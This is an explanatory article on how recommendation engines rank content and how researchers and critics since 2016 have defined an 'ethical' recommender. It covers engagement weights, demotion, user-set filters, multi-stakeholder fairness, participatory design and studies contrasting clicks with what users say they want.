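# Ethical recommendation engines: how researchers and critics have defined them since 2016

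## How does a recommendation engine work, and where do value judgements enter it?

A recommendation engine, or recommender system, is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos, news articles, songs or products for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, suggest films on Netflix and choose which products each shopper sees on Amazon. A search engine also ranks items, but the user's query limits what it can return. A recommender has no such limit, so the company that runs it has almost complete control over what appears.

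Researchers, companies, governments and critics have all called for *ethical* recommendation engines since 2016, but the term has no agreed definition. Some want an engine that screens out unsuitable items. Others want one that recommends what people would choose on reflection, follows a stated list of values, supports democracy or eases hostility between groups. Each proposal changes some part of the same system, and people were making value judgements in every part of it long before anyone used the word "ethical".

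### From a pool of items to a feed

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the large platforms' systems are far more alike than different. Each system gathers candidate items, predicts how the person will respond to each, combines the predictions into a ranking score, applies filters and demotions, and shows the result.

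X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code, as readers objected under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* in August 2026. The notes that X (2026) published with its May release describe two main sources of candidate posts: recent posts from accounts the person follows, and posts from strangers that a model selects as a likely match for the person's past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the person has blocked or muted. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the larger August release, a few thousand posts enter, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed. The scoring stage keeps 15 extra posts because later checks will remove some.

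Choosing the pool of candidate items is already a judgement about what is good for the person. A feed that draws only on followed accounts uses the person's own choices as the standard of relevance, while one that draws on the whole platform relies on a model to estimate what is relevant. An item left out of the pool cannot be recommended at any later step.

The next step is prediction. The classic method is collaborative filtering, which Amazon and Netflix used in their early recommenders. The system finds people whose past behaviour resembles the user's and recommends what those people liked. For example, YouTube explained in 2021 that it may recommend jazz videos to a tennis fan who has never watched one, because other people who watch the same tennis videos also watch jazz. Newer systems use neural networks, but they still work mainly from records of behaviour. They are also less accurate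 than their reputation suggests. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with only a little over 5% even on TikTok.

Somebody also has to decide which responses to predict. X's May list includes likes, replies, reposts, clicks, time spent on a post and new follows, and on the negative side blocks, mutes, reports and taps on "not interested". YouTube also predicts how many stars a viewer would give a video in a survey. A response that isn't predicted can't affect the recommendations. If a system estimates the chance of a reply but not the chance that the person will be glad to have read the post, it will score a good discussion and a shouting match much the same.

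### The ranking score

The core of most large recommenders is a weighted sum. For one person and one item:

score = (weight₁ × chance of response 1) + (weight₂ × chance of response 2) + …

or, in the compact form, score = Σ wᵣ × P(r). Here P(r) is the predicted chance that this person will respond to this item in way r, and wᵣ is the weight that the platform's staff attach to that response. Items with higher scores go nearer the top. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They note that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms.

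An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the weight given to each prediction. A recommender must rank two posts for one person: a quarrel about parking and a guide to mending a puncture. It predicts likes, comments and whether the person would answer "yes" to the survey question "Was this worth your time?" At first, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and the survey answer 0. The company then cuts the weight on comments to 2 and raises the weight on the survey answer to 1.

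| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of "yes" in the survey | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking quarrel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Puncture guide | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The posts swap places. Neither change would have done this alone. With the comment weight cut and no survey term, the quarrel still leads by 0.25 to 0.14, and with the survey term added and comments still at 10, it leads by 1.25 to 0.90. The system's predictions about the person stayed the same, and the order changed because the company decided to give comments less weight and to add the survey term.

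Facebook has made changes of this kind. In 2018 it began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook said it wanted to show people more from friends and family. In 2019 it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high. Narayanan suspects that this repair backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he says nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

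The weights also change often. Twitter's 2023 table, which Social Media Today reproduced, gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. In the August 2026 code, a like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had fallen to 5. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that by December a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Narayanan pointed out in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because its engineers adjusted them so often.

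Each weight in the table multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will respond to the post in a given way. Reports that other people have already filed do not enter the sum. In August a report had a weight of −234 and a like had a weight of 0.5, which led to the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. If the viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the post, the report term subtracts 0.0234 from the score, which is about what a 5% chance of a like adds. Rare responses need large weights to have a noticeable effect, so a large weight partly reflects rarity and partly reflects what X thinks of the response, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

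Platforms then adjust the summed score, and these adjustments are also value judgements. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. It leaves the score of an author's first post unchanged, but multiplies the second by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375 so that one prolific account cannot dominate the feed. Facebook's formula included a multiplier for how close the user is to the poster. Narayanan interprets this as a deliberate attempt to counteract optimization for engagement, because a model optimized only for likes and comments would already have learned how much each person cares about friends' posts.

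### Removal and demotion

A platform that objects to an item can remove it or demote it, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. YouTube, for example, demotes "borderline content", its name for material that comes close to breaking its rules. X's visibility system can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it from the feed. It applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a post dropped from a stranger's feed can still reach a follower.

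Demotion is often harsher than it sounds. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network while the platform lowered each user's chance of seeing it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold, because people who don't see a post can't share it. He doesn't rely on the exact figures, only on how abrupt the effect can be. The user who wrote the post may never learn that it was demoted, since it still appears on the platform and reach varies so much anyway that a drop doesn't prove demotion. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows some users the labels that may limit their posts' visibility, Social Media Today reported.

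Whoever writes the exclusions decides what counts as spam, gore or deception, and which errors to tolerate. Platforms find most of this material with classifiers, which are models that label content. A classifier tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch innocent posts. X accepts more of these mistakes for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts a person follows, a defensible value judgement that the data did not determine.

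### How a company decides that a ranking works

Companies usually test a new ranking on a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else, using measures the company chooses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, which are company-wide goals such as revenue or daily users, team goals over six to twelve months, launch tests of a week or two, and the terms in the ranking formula. The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could refer to any of the four.

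The length of a test can reverse its result. Facebook kept one random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms, which mostly meant weaker defences against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active.

By 2021 Facebook had trained models on surveys to predict whether users would call a post "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. That choice was a value judgement about how much app use to give up for fewer objectionable posts, although it could be mistaken for a test result.

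Such tests cannot detect some harms. If a ranking damages public debate before an election, the damage affects the test group, the comparison group and people who have no account. The two groups may then look the same on every measure.

### Why engagement became the target

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. It became the usual target for practical reasons. A computer cannot directly use a goal like "keep users happy" or "earn more from advertising" to choose one post for one person at one moment, but it can measure engagement with every item shown, within seconds and without asking anybody anything. Engagement data is also abundant. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on watching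 behaviour instead of surveys or thumbs-up buttons because they had orders of magnitude more data on it.

Engagement also earns money, because people who engage come back and see advertisements. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of ranking for engagement, since the normal feeds also ranked posts on many other factors. Engagement is less closely tied to revenue on other kinds of service. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that a subscription service needs people to stay for years, and that recommenders are still poor at optimising for such a distant outcome.

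Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal nobody can measure directly. Engineers have a reasonable case for using it. By ranking content by users' behaviour and not favouring any kind, they avoid imposing their own tastes on millions of people, especially when platforms already face accusations of political bias from every side. A designer who wants to show more work-related posts in the morning has to explain who asked for them.

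Letting behaviour decide what people see assumes that whatever holds their attention is good for them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that tested this assumption. The researchers surveyed each person's values and compared a feed from accounts the person followed with one the algorithm had selected. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the person's values. People reply to posts that anger them, and the system counts those replies as interest.

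The preference doesn't have to appear in the code, either. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code X released in early 2026 was less transparent than it looked. Earlier versions had shown certain preferences in the source. In the new version, he said, a model learns from engagement that anger keeps people on the platform, without anyone having to write that into the code.

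A designer who stops ranking by engagement still has to make value judgements. A chronological feed is also an algorithm, and Narayanan notes that it still rewards accounts that are already popular. Stray and colleagues argue more generally that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories a reader should see, and that software that ranks by optimising needs an objective. They add that the stakeholders, or those affected by recommendations, include users, creators, the platform itself and people who never open the app, about whom clicks provide no information.

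### Why the subject dates from 2016

Amazon had a recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but few philosophers were concerned about poor film suggestions. Social media companies adopted recommenders later, in the 2010s. In 2016, Twitter and Instagram both moved from chronological to ranked feeds. Instagram did so because its users had too many posts to keep up with and were missing 70% of those in their feeds. ByteDance launched TikTok the same year, with the recommender at the centre of the product.

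A BuzzFeed analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that many of the Facebook posts that drew the most engagement about the 2016 US presidential election contained misinformation. Public criticism of feeds grew after the election. Around the same time, researchers began to treat the ethics of recommenders as a subject in itself, and Milano, Taddeo and Floridi surveyed this work in 2020.

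## How did the first researchers define an ethical recommender?

Early researchers mostly thought the ethical problem was that recommenders suggested unsuitable items, so an ethical recommender would screen those items out. They disagreed about who should decide what was unsuitable.

### Filters for unsuitable items

Tang and Winoto (2016), in *I should not recommend it to you*, first tested whether people judge recommendations morally. They varied the potentially harmful content in films, books and games, and asked 111 participants how appropriate it would be to recommend each item to teenagers and to adult couples. The participants drew moral distinctions, objecting to some kinds of content more strongly than to others, and gender played a key part in their judgements, as it had in earlier studies. The paper mainly argues that confidently predicting someone will enjoy an item is not enough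 reason to recommend it, hence the words "even if you will like it" in its full title.

Tang and Winoto proposed adding a second layer to an ordinary recommender. The first layer predicts what the user will like, and the second, an "ethical filter", removes items that conflict with preferences the user has set and can change. For example, someone who enjoys crime dramas but can't bear cruelty to animals could still get crime dramas without the episodes that show it. The filter removes a conflicting item however much the user would probably enjoy it, whereas in a weighted ranking score, a strong enough appeal can outweigh any objection.

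The experiment supports the premise better than it supports the filter, because participants judged what was suitable for other people, whereas the filter applies a user's standards to the user's own recommendations. Many adults watch films that they would not recommend to a 14-year-old. Tang and Winoto also suggested that judgements of suitability could predict how much people trust a recommender, but they presented this as a belief, not a finding.

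Souali and colleagues proposed a different filter in 2011 that users did not set. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, describe it as an "ethical database" of the norms that people in a region generally accept, against which the system checks its recommendations. This spares users from choosing settings, but it treats everyone in a region as if they agreed. A shop that hid wine wherever most people disapprove of drinking would also hide it from the people there who drink. Somebody also has to compile the database, and Milano and colleagues warn that a government could use an ethical filter to keep citizens away from politically sensitive material. They direct this warning at Rodriguez and Watkins, who never proposed a filter, but it applies well to a regional database.

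### A recommender for the good life

In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) had the much larger aim of making recommenders serve eudaemonia, the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life. They argued that people's jobs, friends and books shape their character, so recommenders already influence moral development by influencing some of these choices, and that engineers might as well design them to do it well.

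Rodriguez and Watkins saw a shortage of connected data as the main obstacle. A system that holds only film data can never recommend the perfect novel for the beach. They hoped to draw on linked public datasets about every area of life, and counted 89 that were already connected, with about 4.5 billion relationships among the things they described. If an algorithm also had records of how each person's well-being rose and fell, it could suggest the right vocation, partner or restaurant. The most ambitious version would meet a need before the person felt it. Users would take it on faith that the algorithm knew what was best for them, and the perfect life would become "a well-computed path". The companion paper, *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1* (2009), raised the possibility that algorithms could become better suited to determine a person's course in life than the person, the family or the community.

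A system that removes needs before anybody notices them fits badly with the authors' own account of flourishing. They call flourishing a personal responsibility and say that people flourish by actively meeting their needs, which such a system would leave them little chance to do. Milano and colleagues object more simply that philosophers have spent millennia on what makes a good human life and have not settled it. They consider the proposal unworkable, at least without much more research. Later researchers kept a more modest version of the idea, in which a recommender follows what people would endorse on reflection.

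### From content to conduct

Between 2016 and 2018 Paraschakis, who studied online shops, shifted the focus from what a recommender shows to how the company behaves. According to Milano and colleagues, he identified five areas where ethical problems arise: building profiles of users, publishing data about them, designing the algorithm, designing the interface, and running live experiments on users (A/B tests).

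Paraschakis was concerned with risks that the filters described so far would not prevent. A shop that sold only garden tools would pass every one of them, but it could still leak its customers' purchase histories, put the spades with the highest profit margin under the heading "Recommended for you" and test a worse ranking on a tenth of its customers without telling them. He was also concerned with manipulation, censorship and the identification of people in supposedly anonymous data. His fifth area covers experiments like Facebook's two-year test, which left a random group of users with weaker defences against clickbait.

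His remedies were similar to Tang and Winoto's. He wanted to give users tools to control what the recommender does with their data, filter out marketing bias and censorship, and opt out of experiments. More recently, Kathriarachchi, Alam and Rashid (2026), in *Overcoming Hazards of E-commerce Recommender Systems for Social Good*, consider harms to businesses and society as well as to customers, and the strategies they survey include new laws.

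### A map of the concerns

Milano and colleagues wrote the first systematic survey of the ethics of recommender systems. Their search of five databases returned 533 results, but they found only a handful of studies that treated it as a topic in its own right. Engineers usually describe a recommender's task as "finding good items". Milano and colleagues objected that this leaves open which items are available, what makes a recommendation good and how to measure success, which may mean purchases for a shop or clicks for a news site.

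They then sorted ethical problems by whether the recommender reduces someone's utility (roughly, how well off they are) or violates their rights. They also separated immediate harms from risks of harm. An inaccurate recommendation reduces utility immediately, while an experiment on users puts their utility at risk. Unfair treatment violates a right immediately, and a system that might leak sensitive information puts a right at risk.

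The distinction between utility and rights matters for design because utility comes in degrees, so a company can include it in a ranking score. A right limits what the company may do, so a more enjoyable feed does not make up for a leaked medical history. The distinction between harm and risk matters because exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if nothing bad happens, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who recovers.

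The survey identified six concerns and placed each of them in this grid:

| Concern | Place in the grid | What can go wrong | Remedies in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate content | Utility; immediate harm or risk | The system recommends unsuitable items | Filters set by the user or by region |
| Privacy | Rights; risk | Companies collect data without consent, leak it or infer sensitive facts from it | Separate databases, encryption, data protection law |
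| Autonomy and identity | Rights; immediate harm | The system steers people, or sorts them into categories they would not recognise | Showing users how the system categorises them |
| Opacity | Utility; risk | Users cannot find out why they saw an item | Factual explanations |
| Fairness | Rights; immediate harm | The system reproduces social biases | Weighing the interests of several parties |
| Social effects | Rights; risk | People rarely meet opposing views, or small active groups manipulate the rankings | A choice of ready-made algorithms, more surprising recommendations |

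Collaborative filtering makes several of these problems hard to fix. A person who shares very little data still has limited privacy, since the system can infer what is missing from the behaviour of similar people. The system's profile of that person also changes whenever those other people do something new. "Bought a novelty sweater" may be a more useful category for the system than "dog owner", although few people would describe themselves by that purchase.

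Explaining a recommendation can also affect what the system recommends later. If a shop says it recommends a kettle because the kettle is popular, more people may buy it, and the system will then recommend it more often. The survey traces some unfairness to the data. Yao and Huang pointed out in 2017 that collaborative filtering treats missing ratings as random, although social factors influence what people rate. Farnadi and colleagues added in 2018 that a system's past recommendations affect the data it learns from.

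A whole concern rarely fits in one box of the grid. Milano and colleagues classify inappropriate content under utility, but elsewhere they treat a recommendation that conflicts with the user's values as a matter of rights. They classify social effects under rights, but their example is anti-vaccine propaganda, which they describe as a loss of social utility. The two questions are still useful to ask about any particular feature of a recommender.

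Later work has raised much the same six concerns. *A Literature Review of Ethical Considerations in Recommender Systems*, which covers 97 studies of platforms for user-generated content, uses a very similar list: content appropriateness, privacy, user engagement, transparency, fairness and diversity. Researchers have been slower to build these concerns into their systems. Milano and colleagues noticed that computer scientists had mostly written about privacy, fairness and opacity, for which they already had measures, and had left autonomy and social effects largely to philosophers and social scientists. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that researchers now discuss fairness and autonomy but rarely design for either. They cite a review of research published from 2017 to 2022 on evaluating recommenders, in which measures of fairness remained rare,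 32% of papers used a single measure of success, and over 70% used three or fewer.

### The objection to user-set filters

Filters, privacy controls and opt-outs depend on users to operate them. Milano and colleagues argue that this can unfairly shift responsibility onto them. A company that offers many settings can say that its users are in charge, even though most of them lack the time or knowledge to choose those settings well. Expert users then get more protection than everyone else.

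Settings also reveal information about users. Someone who filters out videos about eating disorders gives the company a clue about their health, and someone with unusually strict privacy settings may seem to have something to hide. If enough people opt out of profiling or experiments, recommendations may also get worse.

The worry about disclosure is weaker than the argument about responsibility, because a system that records every skipped video can often infer what a user wants to avoid without any setting. The argument about responsibility counts against a company that offers filters as its only protection, but it is no reason to withhold them from people who want them.

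It also applies to education, which Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, calls the most effective tool for helping people resist algorithmic manipulation. A school lesson on recommenders mainly helps the pupils who remember it. "Algorethics" is a term from Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican, for building ethical principles into algorithms. Machidon considers this necessary but inadequate, and also wants regulation and research on human behaviour.

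### Counting everyone affected

In their survey, Milano and colleagues criticized earlier work mainly for judging recommenders almost entirely from the recipient's point of view. Musicians, hotel owners and shopkeepers depend on recommendations for their income, and recommendations also have social effects on the wider public. Milano and colleagues wanted designers to consider all of these interests explicitly. On this multi-stakeholder definition, an ethical recommender takes proper account of everyone it affects.

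They drew on Burke, who in 2017 had distinguished fairness to consumers, fairness to the providers who supply the items, and fairness to both. Consumers want the most relevant recommendations, and providers want their work to reach people who might be interested in it.

Suppose a music service has one slot to fill for each of 100 listeners, and two singers to choose from. Every listener has a 51% chance of playing Ana's song and a 49% chance of playing Ben's. If the service ranks by relevance alone, Ana gets every slot and about 51 plays, while Ben gets none. If it divides the slots equally, Ana can expect 25.5 plays and Ben 24.5, which is one fewer play in total.

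Some online shops already make this kind of trade-off by moving slow-selling products up the ranking so that less of the catalogue goes unsold. On the user-centred view, this is a bias in the system. Milano and colleagues think selling more of the catalogue may be a legitimate interest of the shop, and that designers should state this interest openly so that they can decide how much weight to give it against the customer's interest in a more accurate recommendation.

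### Who counts, and how to compare them

In a follow-up, *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi divided the affected parties into users, providers, the platform itself and society. These groups overlap, since the users of a dating app are also its providers and nearly everyone belongs to society. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano named two difficulties with this approach, the individuation problem and the aggregation problem.

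The individuation problem is that the parties in the system's records may not match the people it affects. A "user" who watches cartoons at five o'clock and horror films at midnight may be a family sharing one Netflix account, and a recommendation that suits the account's average taste may suit nobody in the family. Recommendations can also affect people and places that aren't in the records. An app that keeps recommending the same scenic route can damage a wildlife reserve, and a song recommended often enough can change what other musicians write.

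No designer can list every such effect. Milano and colleagues accept this and point out that utilitarians have always had the same trouble foreseeing the consequences of actions. They advise designers to draw a boundary, justify it and leave it open to challenge. This is sensible, but the designers will usually work for the platform.

The aggregation problem is that the parties' interests have no common unit. A music service may measure listeners' satisfaction in plays and musicians' in income, while society may care about other outcomes, such as vaccination rates. The parties' interests can also conflict. A dating app that finds two people a perfect match makes them happy but loses them as customers. Even one person's interests can conflict, since a shopper who wants a disposable plastic gadget also has to live with the waste.

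Milano and colleagues reply that user-centred recommenders make the same comparisons and merely hide them. They are right that ignoring the other parties doesn't avoid the problem, but their reply doesn't explain how to weigh one party's gains against another's losses. The multi-stakeholder definition requires the music service to consider Ana, Ben and the listeners. Somebody still has to choose the weights that determine whether Ben's 24.5 plays are worth what the others lose.

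Their Spotify example shows that some of what providers may be owed depends on more than the ranking. As they describe it, Spotify pools subscription money and divides it among artists in proportion to streams. If two subscribers each paid £10 and Spotify kept nothing, the artists would share £20. If one subscriber played only a pop star, 90 times, and the other played only a harpist, 10 times, the pop star would receive £18 and the harpist £2, although half the money came from the harpist's listener. A recommender that favoured niche musicians could get the harpist more streams, but heavy listeners would still determine where most of the money went.

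Milano concludes that people should evaluate recommenders as they would a social planner, the economist's term for an imagined authority that allocates resources for everyone's benefit. The comparison fits the power that recommenders have over markets, but it fits the companies less well because a platform, unlike the imagined planner, has shareholders and is one of the parties whose interests it is supposed to balance.

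### Designing with the people affected

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, want companies to share that authority. They argue that a company's designers currently set the goals, build the system and choose the tests, while users take part mainly by having their behaviour measured. A recommender built "for social good" in this way will promote the designers' idea of social good. They use the word "stakeholder" because it is familiar, but warn that it obscures the parties' unequal power.

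Their alternative comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way for workers and trade unions to influence the technology in their workplaces. They describe four levels of participation. In consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. In involvement, people have some part in decisions. In participation, they guide the design and can set the agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over the goals and the outcome, including whether the system is fit to launch. The field's ambitions were modest by this standard. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) defined a multi-stakeholder design process as one in which designers identify the affected groups and consult them, and noted that recommender researchers had barely discussed participatory design.

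Studies of fairness at Kiva, a charity that lets people fund small loans, show why consultation may not be enough. Researchers interviewed Kiva's employees and found that they had many different ideas of fairness, partly because they dealt with different groups, such as lenders, borrowers and partner organisations. The study did not include the lenders who use the recommender, whose views an earlier study had examined. The engineers then had to turn such ideas into mathematics, and Ekstrand and colleagues warn that this step can lose details that seemed too obvious to mention. In later work on social media and dating sites, Smith and colleagues took draft measures of fairness back to the providers in focus groups and encouraged them to formalise their own.

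Participation lets the affected people negotiate the weights, which a formula cannot do for them, but it doesn't remove the two problems that Milano named. Someone must decide whom to invite, and Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that the first participants help identify groups the designers have missed. The participants may also want incompatible things, and the paper leaves the details of resolving such conflicts to each case. Even experienced designers find the measures hard to interpret, and nobody can judge some kinds of fairness from their own feed. For example, a listener who doesn't see Ben in their own recommendations can't tell whether he is missing from all 100 listeners' recommendations, which would be evidence of unfairness.

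Said and colleagues endorse the proposal, though two of the three helped write it. Much of the method remains to be developed. Ekstrand and colleagues expect it to start with small systems, because a design team cannot easily represent a global platform's users. Their example is an artists' collective that wants a recommender to help buyers choose among its members' work. They also acknowledge that sharing power can conflict with a commercial platform's need to make money from sales and engagement.

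## Should it follow what people click, what they say, or what they would endorse?

Participatory design is meant to help the people whom a recommender's designers overlook. Many critics make the more basic complaint that recommenders fail even their users. People spend an evening watching videos and then wish they hadn't. For these critics, an ethical recommender serves its user's real interests.

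A company can look for evidence of those interests in what people do or in what they say. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests they want, so someone who watches ten videos of car crashes seems to want more of them. Stated preferences are what the person says they want. Critics often care most about what people would endorse with more information and time to think, but no company can observe that directly.

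### Time well spent

Tristan Harris, a former "design ethicist" at Google, made this complaint famous. He left the company in 2016 to run Time Well Spent, a non-profit campaign. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions of two billion…* lists the campaign's methods as public advocacy, ethical design standards, education and policy recommendations.

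In *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), a talk at Stanford, Harris traced his doubts to his own start-up, Apture, which made a tool that let readers highlight something on a web page and learn more about it. He recruited his staff by talking about learning, but he sold the tool to the *Economist* by promising that readers would spend longer on its website. He thought Facebook had the same problem on a much larger scale, because its mission was to connect the world while its share price depended on how much attention it captured.

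Harris rejected the assumption that "if you clicked it that's what you wanted", since people also click on things that outrage or upset them. He did not expect companies to fix this on their own, because Snapchat, for example, could not drop the "streaks" that bring people back every day without losing ground to its rivals. He hoped that phone makers such as Apple, whose income depends less on attention, would redesign home screens and notifications around what people would choose on reflection. He also favoured products that users pay for, because the user is then the customer.

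His evidence was mostly his own experience, but the phrase caught on. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted time on Facebook to be "well spent" and announced that the site would shift its focus to "meaningful social interactions"; he expected the change to reduce time on the site at first, as Ingram reported in *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*.

### The case for alignment, and a reply

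In 2019 Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wrote the post *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. They called a recommender "aligned" if it served what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. One of their ideas was a monthly summary of how a person had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education. The person would set an ideal division, and the recommender would gradually steer towards it.

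Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time annually. They reasoned that if aligned recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life each year. The arithmetic is right, but nobody had measured the 1%, and Vendrov admitted having very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Their main argument was that the work would also help researchers align more advanced AI.

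Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that he was not convinced recommenders had a major problem. The evidence of harm consisted of four links, two of them to news articles. Without a specific problem to fix, he argued, nobody could tell whether a change would help or hurt, so the number of people it would reach was no reason to make it. He gave examples of how well-intentioned changes could go wrong. A company might collect too few considered judgements and train a model that rewards something terrible that nobody had rated. It might collect them from unusually earnest people and ruin the service for anyone who wants mindless fun. Or it might let people describe what they want in plain language, and they would ask for evidence that their opponents are awful.

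Vendrov conceded that the evidence was weak, and the post now includes that concession. He still thought some changes, such as optimising for people's considered judgement, would help even if recommenders were doing no particular harm. Shah's objection is hard to answer in the abstract. But it applies equally to the changes platforms already make all the time, so it is a better argument for testing changes than for leaving recommenders alone.

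A Netflix engineer who joined the discussion did not know what "aligned" meant in practice. The engineer said that people surely preferred Netflix's recommendations to random ones, and that the company already had a financial reason to keep them subscribed, whether or not they watched much. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. The engineer asked what Netflix should conclude if it recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled. Harris's preference for paid products does not resolve this, since Netflix's users already pay.

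### Why clicks mislead

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a company could sincerely try to make its users happy and still fail. They compare the company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

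Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and wants to leave once it has got enough out of it. A session therefore has two phases, before and after the reflective self has had enough.

In the first phase, the user still gets something from each item. After every item there is a chance *q* that they want more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second phase, the user has had enough but stays for as long as the items keep tempting them. If each item has a chance *p* of doing so, this phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If *v* is the average value of an item in the first phase and *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have been doing, then:

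session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

user's gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the gain would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app and the session length is zero.

In an invented example with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, a company starts with a feed that is not moreish at all and considers two replacements.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | User's gain |
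|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Both replacements lengthen the average session from five items to eight. A company that measured only session length would think them equally good, although one raises the user's gain to 8 and the other cuts it to 2. If the company then made the moreish feed even more moreish, sessions would grow until they averaged ten items and the user gained nothing. Any further increase would make the user quit, and the company would see its most engaged users delete their accounts with no warning in the data.

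Gripping content may also be better content, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 2 to 2.4. The user would stay for one extra item, but their gain would rise from 5 to 6, so a ban on everything tempting would make them worse off.

Changing the business model doesn't remove the problem, because the company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model already has no advertisers and wants only to help. They point out that an altruist who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from the same behavioural data would have the same problem.

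The model uses no data from real users and assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. It may also be too optimistic, since in it the reflective self always knows whether a visit will be worth it. Many people open apps they expect to regret opening.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking departs from what its users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether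 they wanted to see tweets like it.

The comparison with followed accounts matters because people who follow angry accounts will get angry tweets under any ranking. The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the answers vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
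| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking kept people on the site for longer. Participants nevertheless liked its choice of political tweets less than a plain list of the latest ones. This supports the critics only on politics, because across all tweets people slightly preferred the engagement feed. The researchers had also predicted that the ranking would make people happier and less angry, on the theory that contented users come back, but it made them both happier and angrier.

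Milli and colleagues then built a feed based on people's ratings. They took the 20 or so tweets each person had rated, scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

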